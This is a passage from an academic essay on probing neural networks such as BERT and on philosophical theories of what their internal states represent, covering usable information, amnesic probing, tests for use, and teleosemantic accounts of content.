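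The six negative results can't be true differences in mutual information. They arose because the probes had too little data to find all the information. In those languages, the information was apparently easier to learn from fastText's vectors than from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should focus on defining this ease of extraction.

### Information in a form that a decoder can use

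Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had proposed such a definition shortly before, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of an intercepted coded message, which tells someone with unlimited computing power as much about the enemy's plans as the original text would, but tells everyone else practically nothing until someone decrypts it.

Their definition replaces the true probabilities with the best predictions available to a restricted family of decoders, V. The entropy H_V(**Z** | **h**) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve when given the activation, H_V(**Z**) is the lowest it can achieve without it, and the usable information is

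I_V(**h** → **Z**) = H_V(**Z**) − H_V(**Z** | **h**).

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the quantity measures how much information a linear probe can extract from the state.

Suppose two units are each on or off at random, and a property holds when exactly one of them is on. The two units together determine whether the property holds, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of their values helps to predict the property, because whether the first unit being on counts for or against it depends entirely on the second. The best linear decoder can only give both answers a probability of 50 per cent, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes a unit that is on exactly when the property holds, the linearly usable information in that layer is 1 bit.

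This answers the argument from the data processing inequality. The new layer has made information usable without adding any, so the theorem still holds, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out. It also makes sense to ask whether BERT's tenth layer has more usable information than its second, or than the raw sentence.

The answer depends on the choice of V, the set of probes allowed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to avoid a strict limit on the probe by counting its complexity in the score. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to convey or learn the probe. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags therefore scores badly even if it is accurate.

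Harding suggests a more principled approach, treating probes as proxies for the rest of the network. The researcher wants to know what later layers could extract from a state, so the probes should be ones those layers could plausibly implement. If the downstream part is linear, the probes should be linear too. Harding thinks the general problem of choosing probes is still open, but her approach explains why both sides had a point. A probe far more powerful than anything downstream will find information the network can't extract, while one that is too weak may miss information the network can extract easily. Even a well-chosen probe can't show that the network actually extracts the information the probe finds.

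### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the check on whether high accuracy reflects the network or the probe. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had already questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method prompts the model itself to produce the tags. Other tests had suggested that this method was the most selective of those compared, yet it reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags.

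Many researchers now design the control around whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

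A probe can also be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal what capabilities a request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for a classifier that knew only which words the request contained. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the figures were 60 and 39 per cent. The probe was therefore relying partly on wording, or on something correlated with it, but it had much more information to use than the classifier did. By the data-processing argument, all of this information was already in the text, so the comparison measures how much easier the model has made it to find.

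Linear probes remain common, but they can miss a lot of information. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 32 per cent accuracy, while a probe with its own attention mechanism reached 88 per cent. An identical attention probe trained on random labels reached 28 per cent, which the paper takes as evidence that the successful probe was reading the answer rather than working it out. This control is weaker than it looks because the random labels had no connection to the questions, so even a probe capable of working out answers could not have learned from them to predict the model's answers. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a harder test because the tagged words recur in the test set, so a probe can score well by learning which tag goes with each word.

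Researchers have also changed how they evaluate probes because of accidental correlations in the data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to a probe's performance on new kinds of data than to its accuracy on familiar data, partly because earlier probes for truth had failed on sentences containing "not". Probes now also serve as safety monitors, for instance to detect misuse, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. A monitor only has to be reliable, so for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the network or the probe computes the information.

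### Why carrying information is not enough

Mutual information is symmetric, so the activations carry as much information about part of speech as part of speech carries about the activations. Representation runs in one direction, since a map represents a city but the city doesn't represent the map. Baker and colleagues point out that if information were enough, causes would represent their effects as well as effects their causes, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Usable information isn't symmetric, since a message can be easy to encrypt and very hard to decrypt. But this asymmetry is only a difference in how hard it is to predict each variable from the other, and the easier prediction can run in either direction.

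Information is also present nearly everywhere, including in raw sentences, encrypted messages and untrained networks. Requiring that a simple decoder be able to read the information excludes many of these cases, but the drug-likeness probes show that it does not exclude all of them.

Information also doesn't single out one content for a state, as the example of the cell in the visual cortex showed. Dretske accepted that, on his definition, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. Researchers could likewise train one successful probe for whether a word is a noun and another for whether it is plural from the same state, and better probes would only add more candidates for its content.

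## Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe is separate from the network it reads, and training one on BERT doesn't change BERT's outputs. So even a perfect probe for part of speech doesn't show whether BERT's later layers use the information. If they don't, the information can't explain why BERT got the sentence about waltzes wrong.

### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. To make tense useless, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only singulars. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally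 large sets of ordinary pairs, in which these properties varied.

In one recurrent network, a probe recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy after the past-only training and 82.9 per cent after the ordinary training, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For the number of the subject, the figures were 78.8 and 79.5 per cent. These scores are too close to show which network could have benefited from the property.

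Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, but it was again nearly the same for both kinds of training data.

The automatic rules for tense agreed with the labels of an existing benchmark only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-only set. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network classified two strings of letters by whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Probes were less accurate on networks with fewer units. A network with spare capacity may carry irrelevant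 information because nothing in its training forces it to discard any.

### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists who decode brain scans face the same problem. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what the classifier relies on.

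Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where columns of cells respond to lines of a particular orientation. In humans the columns are about 2 millimetres across. A typical scan measures activity in blocks more than 2 millimetres wide, which should be too coarse to separate the columns, but classifiers can still identify from a scan which orientation a person is looking at. They might be using slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns, large-scale biases in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. On at least some of these explanations, the classifier identifies the orientation in a way that the brain doesn't, even though the region does represent orientation.

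Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to which brain region specialises in motion. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Researchers who study artificial networks can read the exact numbers that the next layer receives, whereas a brain scan gives only an indirect, blurred measure of what neurons pass to one another. Even with exact numbers, a probe can pick up a difference that the next layer ignores. Being able to change those numbers precisely and run the rest of the network again helps more.

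### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared how well a probe could read a property with how much damage followed when they removed it. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which is easiest to follow for a yes/no property. A linear probe gives an activation **r** the score **θ**·**r** + *b*, where **θ** is the probe's list of weights and *b* is a constant. The method subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along **θ**:

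**r**′ = **r** − (**θ**·**r** / |**θ**|²) **θ**.

Suppose **θ** is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the activations for a singular and a plural noun are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The probe's scores are 10 and −10, so it separates them. After the subtraction, the activations are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and both scores are zero, so the probe can't tell them apart. But the two activations still differ, so a probe with different weights might separate them. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.

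Removing directions could harm a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They did this at BERT's final layer, just before it predicts words. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) |
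|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that a later stage doesn't use. A linear probe could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information improved word prediction by 0.2 points. Removing coarse part of speech worsened it by 32 points. Removing named entities worsened it by only 11, although the probe was slightly more accurate for named entities.

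Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage. Six properties are too few to show that the two are uncorrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries alone show that an accurate probe doesn't imply that the network uses the information.

Removing dependency labels greatly reduced BERT's accuracy, but it took away 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. When the researchers hid each word that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to 4.7 per cent in both conditions. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Coarse part of speech passed the same test. Removing it reduced accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for random directions.

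### Harding's test for use

Harding defines in general terms what such experiments approximate. Suppose an activation *h* carries information about a property *Z*, and an intervention *a* changes *h* to *a*(*h*). The test has three steps.

The intervention must first make *Z* harder to read for the rest of the network. Nobody knows how the later layers decode *Z*, if they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. For every successful probe *g* that is a plausible proxy for the later layers, the probe's answer has to become less certain:

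H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)).

She calls this the ablate condition. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 95 per cent, the entropy of its answer is 0.29 bits. An intervention that lowers the probability to 70 per cent raises the entropy to 0.88 bits and meets the condition for that probe. Lowering it to 5 per cent would not meet the condition, because the probe would then favour the opposite answer and the entropy would still be 0.29 bits.

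The control condition requires everything else to stay the same. For every other property *Y*, and every successful and plausible probe for *Y*, the probe's answers before and after the intervention should be nearly identical:

D(*g*_Y(*h*) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Finally, the researcher runs the rest of the network. If the network performs worse on the task, it was using the information about *Z*.

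Harding shows why the control condition matters with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in the gap. Suppose a researcher thinks this is because BERT represents both the number of each noun and the sentence's grammatical structure. The researcher removes the information about number, and BERT now gives "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability, as predicted. But the same intervention may also have damaged the information about grammatical structure. BERT might then still represent "man" as singular and "children" as plural, and fail because it no longer represents which of them is the subject.

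The last step needs care when the state is wrong. If BERT rejects the waltzes sentence because a state marks "waltzes" as a verb, erasing part of speech could improve the answer. Taken literally, the definition would then count the information as unused on that input, even though it caused the error. It is safer to establish use on sentences that the network handles correctly, or on average over the task, before examining its errors.

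### Why experiments can only approximate the test

The architecture of the later layers rules out some decoders, but an unlimited number of plausible ones remain. An intervention that stops one probe from reading the information may leave it readable by another decoder, and the network might rely on one that nobody tried. Harding proposes treating probes as samples by training several successful ones, checking the condition for all of them, and stopping when there are enough to make an exception unlikely. Another option is to hide random parts of the activation while training the probe, so that the probe can't depend on a single copy when the activation holds the information in several places.

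Iterative nullspace projection removes the information that many linear probes use, but a non-linear probe can often still recover the property afterwards. If the later layers can also decode it non-linearly, the method fails even the ablate condition.

The control condition has a similar problem, since nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour. Extra probes take little compute, so it makes sense to include too many rather than too few. Choosing the smallest change that works may also partly protect properties nobody thought of.

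Removing one feature may unavoidably affect others. In the pentagon described earlier, where five features share two dimensions, erasing the first feature's direction leaves only one dimension. The second and third features then point the same way along it, with lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, so the network can no longer distinguish the third feature at full strength from the second at 62 per cent strength.

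Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a label had also removed other information. They attached the correct label to each altered activation and retrained the final word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 74 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had destroyed other information too. Full recovery suggests that only the label was removed but does not prove it, because the retrained step may have learned to use the label to make up for other losses.

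Harding also points out that nullspace projection does more than her condition requires. It makes the linear probe maximally uncertain, when any increase in uncertainty would do. Her alternative is to adjust the activation in small steps so as to minimise

loss(*Z*) + Σ λ_Y · loss(*Y*).

The first term is low when the probe for *Z* gives every answer equal probability. The other terms are low when the probes for other properties give the same answers as before, and the researcher chooses each λ_Y according to how important it is to keep *Y* intact. This builds the control condition into the intervention, but only for the listed properties.

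If two properties are correlated closely enough, there may be no intervention that changes one without the other. Harding says that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two the network represents.

Even a well-targeted change can produce an activation unlike any that the network normally computes. Later layers may then behave abnormally for reasons unrelated to *Z*, and these effects can grow from layer to layer. One remedy is to measure the change's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output.

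### Changes that fit the content

If altering a state makes the output worse, the state has some causal influence. That is easy to show, because enough random noise would also make the output worse. An experiment shows that the network uses the state as information about number only if the output changes as it would if the number were different. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a state's causal role must fit its hypothesised content.

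Suppose an intervention removes BERT's information about whether "man" in Harding's sentence is singular or plural. BERT should then give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities, but verbs that make sense there should still be more probable than other words. If it starts to predict "purple", the intervention has affected something other than number. Changing the encoded number of "man" from singular to plural should make "wave" more probable than "waves". Changing the encoded number of "children" from plural to singular should make no difference to the verb, provided that BERT has identified the subject correctly. A researcher can write down all these predictions in advance, and general damage to the network would be very unlikely to satisfy all of them.

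The part-of-speech experiment partly meets this standard. After Elazar and colleagues removed the part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced grammatical words with words that carry more meaning. In their examples, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. We would expect these mistakes if BERT no longer had information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

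The results for different kinds of word are also consistent with this. With the words hidden, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction almost determines the word, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates.

Replacing one content with another is usually more informative than removing it, because the replacement should produce a particular new answer, not just a worse one. Harding calls this a modify intervention. It moves the outputs of the plausible probes for *Z* towards a chosen answer and leaves the other probes unchanged. To test for misrepresentation, she uses the special case where the chosen answer is the true one. The simplest way to attempt a modify intervention is to copy an activation from a second input that differs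 only in *Z*. Such pairs are hard to find outside simple examples, and the method assumes that the network represents the second input correctly.

Feucht and colleagues (2026) made a replacement of this kind by copying part of Llama-3.1-8B's activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". The later layers treated 14 as the running total in a calendar problem and converted it into the second month. If the copied state had only carried over the answer to the first prompt, the model should have said "14". The new answer depended on both the inserted content and the question, as we would expect if the model was using that content.

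The weekday circle in the same model contrasts with this. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state part of the way to the next day, the hour the model predicted barely changed, though it did change when they moved the state outside the circle's plane. The model evidently uses information about the time of day that it holds elsewhere, and hardly uses whatever the position between two days carries. This example is less clean than the phrase boundaries, because the position between days may have carried very little information.

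### Grammatical number and verb agreement

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the whole procedure to grammatical number. They distinguish a functional encoding, which the network relies on, from a spurious one, which a probe can read but the network can't be shown to use. To find a functional encoding, they start with a task that requires the property. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". It can't do this reliably without the number of "boy", and the plural "keys" would mislead a system that just uses the nearest noun.

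They tested a 12-layer version of BERT on sentences from Wikipedia. Each activation has 768 numbers, so their linear probe has 768 weights and a constant. In every layer, the probe removed nearly 100 per cent of the uncertainty about whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together did about as well. Judging by the probes, BERT could have one "singular or plural" direction for both nouns and verbs.

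Lasri and colleagues intervened on BERT by removing the linear information about number with nullspace projection, then measured how often it still chose the right verb form. They conclude that BERT does rely on a linear encoding of number, but that it uses separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, even though a probe can find an encoding shared by both. This gap between decodability and use is subtler than the one for phrase boundaries, because BERT does use the property. A researcher who relied on the shared probe would correctly conclude that BERT uses number but would misidentify the encoding it uses.

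They also traced how information about grammatical number gets from the noun to the verb. This happens between the third and eighth layers, and most of the information travels through other words in the sentence.

Millière and Buckner call the result strong evidence that the model causally uses the encoded information. That seems fair, though the agreement score alone can't distinguish the loss of number information from general damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that BERT first gives "goes" a probability of 60 per cent and "go" 2 per cent. An intervention that removes only number might leave both at 31 per cent. One that damages the whole activation might leave both at 0.1 per cent, with the rest going to unrelated words. In either case, BERT would choose between the two forms more or less at random and score close to 50 per cent. Checking the combined probability of "go" and "goes"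 would distinguish the two cases. Switching the number instead of erasing it would also work, since general damage wouldn't be expected to make BERT favour "go".

### What a null result leaves open

If trying to remove a property from a layer doesn't change the network's output, the network may still use that property. The intervention may have missed the form that later layers use, or those layers may have rebuilt the property from what was left. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it, and their accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

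The researcher may also have intervened in the wrong place. By BERT's tenth layer, number has already passed from the noun to the verb, so removing it from the noun there should have little effect, however much BERT depended on it earlier. Similarly, removing phrase boundaries from the final layer didn't reduce accuracy when the words were visible, but removing them from some of the middle layers did when the words were hidden, if only slightly for the starts of phrases. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT's last step doesn't use phrase boundaries to reproduce a visible word, but not the broader claim that BERT never uses them.

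Ravichander and colleagues say that if a network keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed, it doesn't need the property for the task. But the network could still have been using the property before it was suppressed. A pilot with two working altimeters can lose the one she is reading and fly just as well with the other. Networks can have backups too, and a researcher who suspects one would have to disable both copies together.

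Changing a state may have no effect on behaviour because the task does not require that state. Baker and colleagues give the example of neurons that hold an item in working memory when the item turns out not to matter. The memory system is using their activity, even though it has no visible effect on behaviour. The network might also rely on a relation between several states, and changing any one of them could leave that relation largely intact.

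## Settling what the state is about

Suppose a probe can read part of speech from a state in BERT, and changing the state changes BERT's judgements in the expected way. The state might still be about something that usually goes with being a verb, such as the ending "-es". When BERT took the noun "waltzes" for a verb, the state was wrong if it is about verbs, but if it is about the ending, it was right and the mistake came from somewhere else. Philosophers have argued about this kind of ambiguity since the 1980s, often using the example of a frog that snaps at flies, whose visual state might be about flies or about small, dark, moving things.

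### Why "fly" and not "fly or bee"

The frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and makes the frog snap at them. Suppose 90 of every 100 responses in one pond are to flies and 10 are to bees. We would like to say the tectum's responding state means "fly" and is wrong about the bees. But when this state occurs, the probability of a fly is only 0.9, while the probability of a fly or a bee is 1. If a state means whatever it carries the most reliable information about, this one means "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

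In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a horse in poor light triggering the brain state that dogs normally trigger, a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. They add that even when a dog is present, it is only one link in a causal chain that includes the light it reflects and the image on the retina. We can't explain from information alone why the state should be about the dog rather than another link.

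One possible reply, similar to one Dretske suggested in 1981, is to count only what the state responded to while the animal was learning. Fodor objected that a frog that had met only flies while learning would still have responded to a bee, so the state was already one that flies or bees could set off. Likewise, the absence of bees from a network's training data doesn't show that the network could have told them from flies.

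Causal influence doesn't settle what the state is about either. Stimulating the tectum can make the frog snap, but the same snap would catch a fly, a bee or a plastic pellet. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, while theories based on information do badly with abstract concepts such as democracy. Many theories therefore combine the two. The combination still doesn't rule out "fly or bee" as the content, because the state also carries information about the presence of a fly or bee, and snapping is a suitable response to either. Millière and Buckner conclude that a theory of content must also specify what the state is supposed to respond to, which requires an account of functions.

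### Three views of the frog

On the most widely held account, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantic theories likewise explain misrepresentation as a failure of the state, or the mechanism behind it, to perform its function.

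This doesn't yet give the frog's state a single content. In the frog's ancestors, the state responded to small, dark, moving things, which were usually flies, and the flies were food. All three facts are part of the history of selection, and philosophers disagree about which one fixes the content.

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the frog that acts on the state, and asks what had to be true for that part to do its job in the way that got it selected. Snapping helped past frogs only when it put food in their stomachs, so on this theory the state means roughly "frog food" and may never have meant "fly". The state is wrong when a plastic pellet triggers it, but when a bee does, it is wrong only if bees are no good to frogs as food.

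Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), bases the state's content on what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system can detect a certain size, contrast and movement, but not nutrition, and natural selection favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to those features. The state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", so it is accurate when the pellet triggers it. It would be inaccurate if a damaged nerve triggered it when nothing was there. Neander argues that this content fits how neuroscientists explain the animal's vision.

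In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske holds that the important functions come from learning. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a certain tone is sounding. Some of its neurons already respond to the tone, and because they do, learning gives them control over the lever pressing. They acquire the function of indicating the tone, and if a similar sound later activates them, they misrepresent it as the tone. This account doesn't settle what the frog's state means, because the frog's wiring is largely innate. Dretske held that natural selection explains why frogs with such wiring exist today, but not why a particular frog's tectum makes it snap.

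The disagreement between Millikan and Neander matters for the waltzes claim. Suppose BERT's early layers set the state mainly in response to the ending "-es", and its later layers use the state to check whether the sentence has a verb in the right place. On a view like Neander's, the state would be about the ending and right about "waltzes", and the later layers would be at fault for relying on it. But the later layers do their job properly only when the word is a verb, so on a view like Millikan's, the state would be about verbs and wrong about "waltzes". The processing is the same on both views, so no further probing could show which is right.

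### Shea's task functions

Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts with what the whole system achieves. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, so that the system tends to produce it now because of what it led to in the past. Catching prey is a task function for frogs because they catch prey at many distances and angles, and frogs that caught prey left more descendants.

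Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three processes that can do the stabilising. The first is natural selection, which works over generations. The second occurs when an outcome helps an individual system to persist, as eating does. The third is learning from feedback, which can strengthen behaviour that led to a good result. Landau and Keren point out that Shea also allows functions that come from design.

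A state's content then depends on which of its correlations explains how the system performs its task function. The frog's state correlates with small dark things and with food, but snapping at small dark things became a stable habit because they tended to be food. Williams reports that Shea therefore describes the frog's task as catching flies, or nutritious objects. This is close to Millikan's answer. It remains somewhat vague between "fly" and "food", but that would matter only if the frog met a fly it couldn't digest.

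Applying the theory to a network requires looking at its training data. If the sentences BERT learned to judge included many nouns ending in "-es", and BERT judged those sentences correctly because the state distinguished the nouns from verbs, then the state's correlation with verbs explains BERT's success better than its correlation with the ending does. If nearly every word with that ending was a verb, both correlations explain the success equally well, and there may be no fact about whether the state represents verbs or the ending.

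### What training stabilises

Shea's theory suits neural networks because they learn from feedback during training. What training stabilises depends on that feedback. In pre-training, the first and longest stage for a language model, the loss for each token is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This formula has no term for whether the text is true.

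Suppose 95 of every 100 sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw", and 5 with "Kraków". A model that gives the two names probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent has an average loss of 0.29 bits on that word, the lowest possible. A model that reverses these probabilities has a loss of 4.11 bits. These figures depend only on the text, so they would be the same if the 95 sentences were all false, and training would then push the model towards the false answer. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. True continuations are often probable, but their probability drives the changes to the weights.

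Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores become the reward for further training. The raters often have instructions to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams thinks this changes the task, since the process now selects against some false answers because they are false.

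Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about human feedback. They don't think a model has to be especially accurate for its states to be about the world. If training selected the states for helping to produce true answers, a false answer counts as a failure, and even a model that often fails can have states with that function. They compare such a model to prey animals that keep raising false alarms because missing a real predator would be worse.

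But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, feedback stabilises the mistaken answer. We could therefore describe the task as giving true answers or as giving answers that raters believe, much as we could describe the frog as catching food or catching small dark things. The model's link to the world therefore depends on the raters. That link is still useful where raters check answers and are mostly right, because the truth of an answer is then a large part of why it earned a reward. Where they can't check, for instance on hard technical questions, the case for saying that training stabilised true answers is much weaker.

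Facts are among the causes of what pre-training rewards too, since most texts say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is. This also makes the contrast between pre-training and training on raters' judgments less sharp. But raters are trying to tell true answers from false ones, whereas pre-training rewards a model just as much for predicting a novelist's inventions as for predicting an encyclopaedia.

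### If Poland moved its capital

Williams tests these ideas with an imaginary case. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it, and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw".

If the model has had only pre-training, answering "Warsaw" is a success, because its task is to produce a probable continuation and "Warsaw" is still the most probable one. If it has also had feedback that favoured true answers, "Warsaw" is an error, because the answer was rewarded for being true and it no longer is. The two models could give the same answer for the same immediate reasons, and only the one trained with feedback would have failed.

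These verdicts concern the model's output. A state inside the model could have a different status, because a part can have a different function from the whole. Williams imagines a purely pre-trained model that keeps an accurate record of each country's capital and uses it as a step towards predicting text. When the context suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model starts from the correct answer and adjusts it. After the move to Kraków, the record would be wrong about Poland, although the "Warsaw" it led to would still be a good prediction.

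Another pre-trained model might have no such record and rely directly on which names tend to occur together. Its state would then be about patterns in text, and would still be correct after the move. Both models have the same training objective, so we can't use it to determine which one we have. Williams proposes experiments to distinguish them by testing whether success depends on a match with the real capitals or with the statistics of the text.

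### Whether researchers may choose the task

Harding avoids the question of what training stabilised by letting the researcher stipulate a task. Her test for use is whether performance on that task gets worse. Williams objects that the success conditions should come from the model's own history, so he criticises an experiment that scored two purely pre-trained models by whether they named the right country for a city. He thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as continuations of text.

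Stipulating a task is reasonable when the question is how a network does something. A researcher may want to know which states help BERT pick the right verb form, whatever BERT was trained for, and the answer can be objective once the task is fixed. But stipulating a task can't show that the network itself has made an error. Someone could stipulate that a frog's task is to catch plastic pellets and find that its tectum helps it do so, but it would be strange to conclude that the frog is mistaken whenever it eats a fly.

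In the Kraków case, whether "Warsaw" is right depends entirely on how the researcher describes the task. Calling it a geography quiz makes the answer wrong, and calling it text prediction makes the answer right, though the model is the same. The choice matters less for grammar, because tracking grammar helps a model predict text. It matters most for claims about the world outside the text, where the true answer and the probable one can differ.

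### Systems that learn only from text

Some critics doubt that a system trained only on text could have states about anything other than text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. In their best-known example, as Williams retells it, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and answers one of the islanders itself, with signals like those the other would have sent. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus may reply sensibly, but it has never encountered a coconut and has nothing to connect the signal to. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

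The example is mainly about understanding, which is more than having a state that represents something, but it raises a similar worry about representation. If the octopus has only ever dealt with signals, it is hard to see why any of its states should be about coconuts rather than the signal for coconuts.

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for neural networks the vector grounding problem. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that a state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

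They argue that an indirect link is enough to meet the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model likewise learns from text written by people who live in the world. Williams sees a difficulty, because people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would be a serious problem if information required a perfect correlation. But most probing research relies on a weaker notion of information, which only requires text to make some facts about coconuts more probable than others, and text clearly does this.

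The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback, for the reasons already given. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can be enough in some domains. The same fact can be expressed in many ways. A model could learn separately that "Warsaw" is likely after "the capital of Poland is", "the Polish parliament meets in" and "the Polish president flew home to", or it could learn once that Warsaw is Poland's capital and use that in all three cases. The second method takes up much less of the model's capacity, so training should tend to favour it. If it does, one of the model's states has the function of tracking the capital, which helps the model as a whole perform its function of predicting text, just as a heart helps an animal survive by pumping blood.

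This is a good argument that such states could arise, but it can't show that they have. The same efficiency would favour any compact summary of the text, including one that tracks what people say about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument works best for board games, where fixed rules determine which moves can appear in a transcript. They expect it to hold for general language models only in limited domains.

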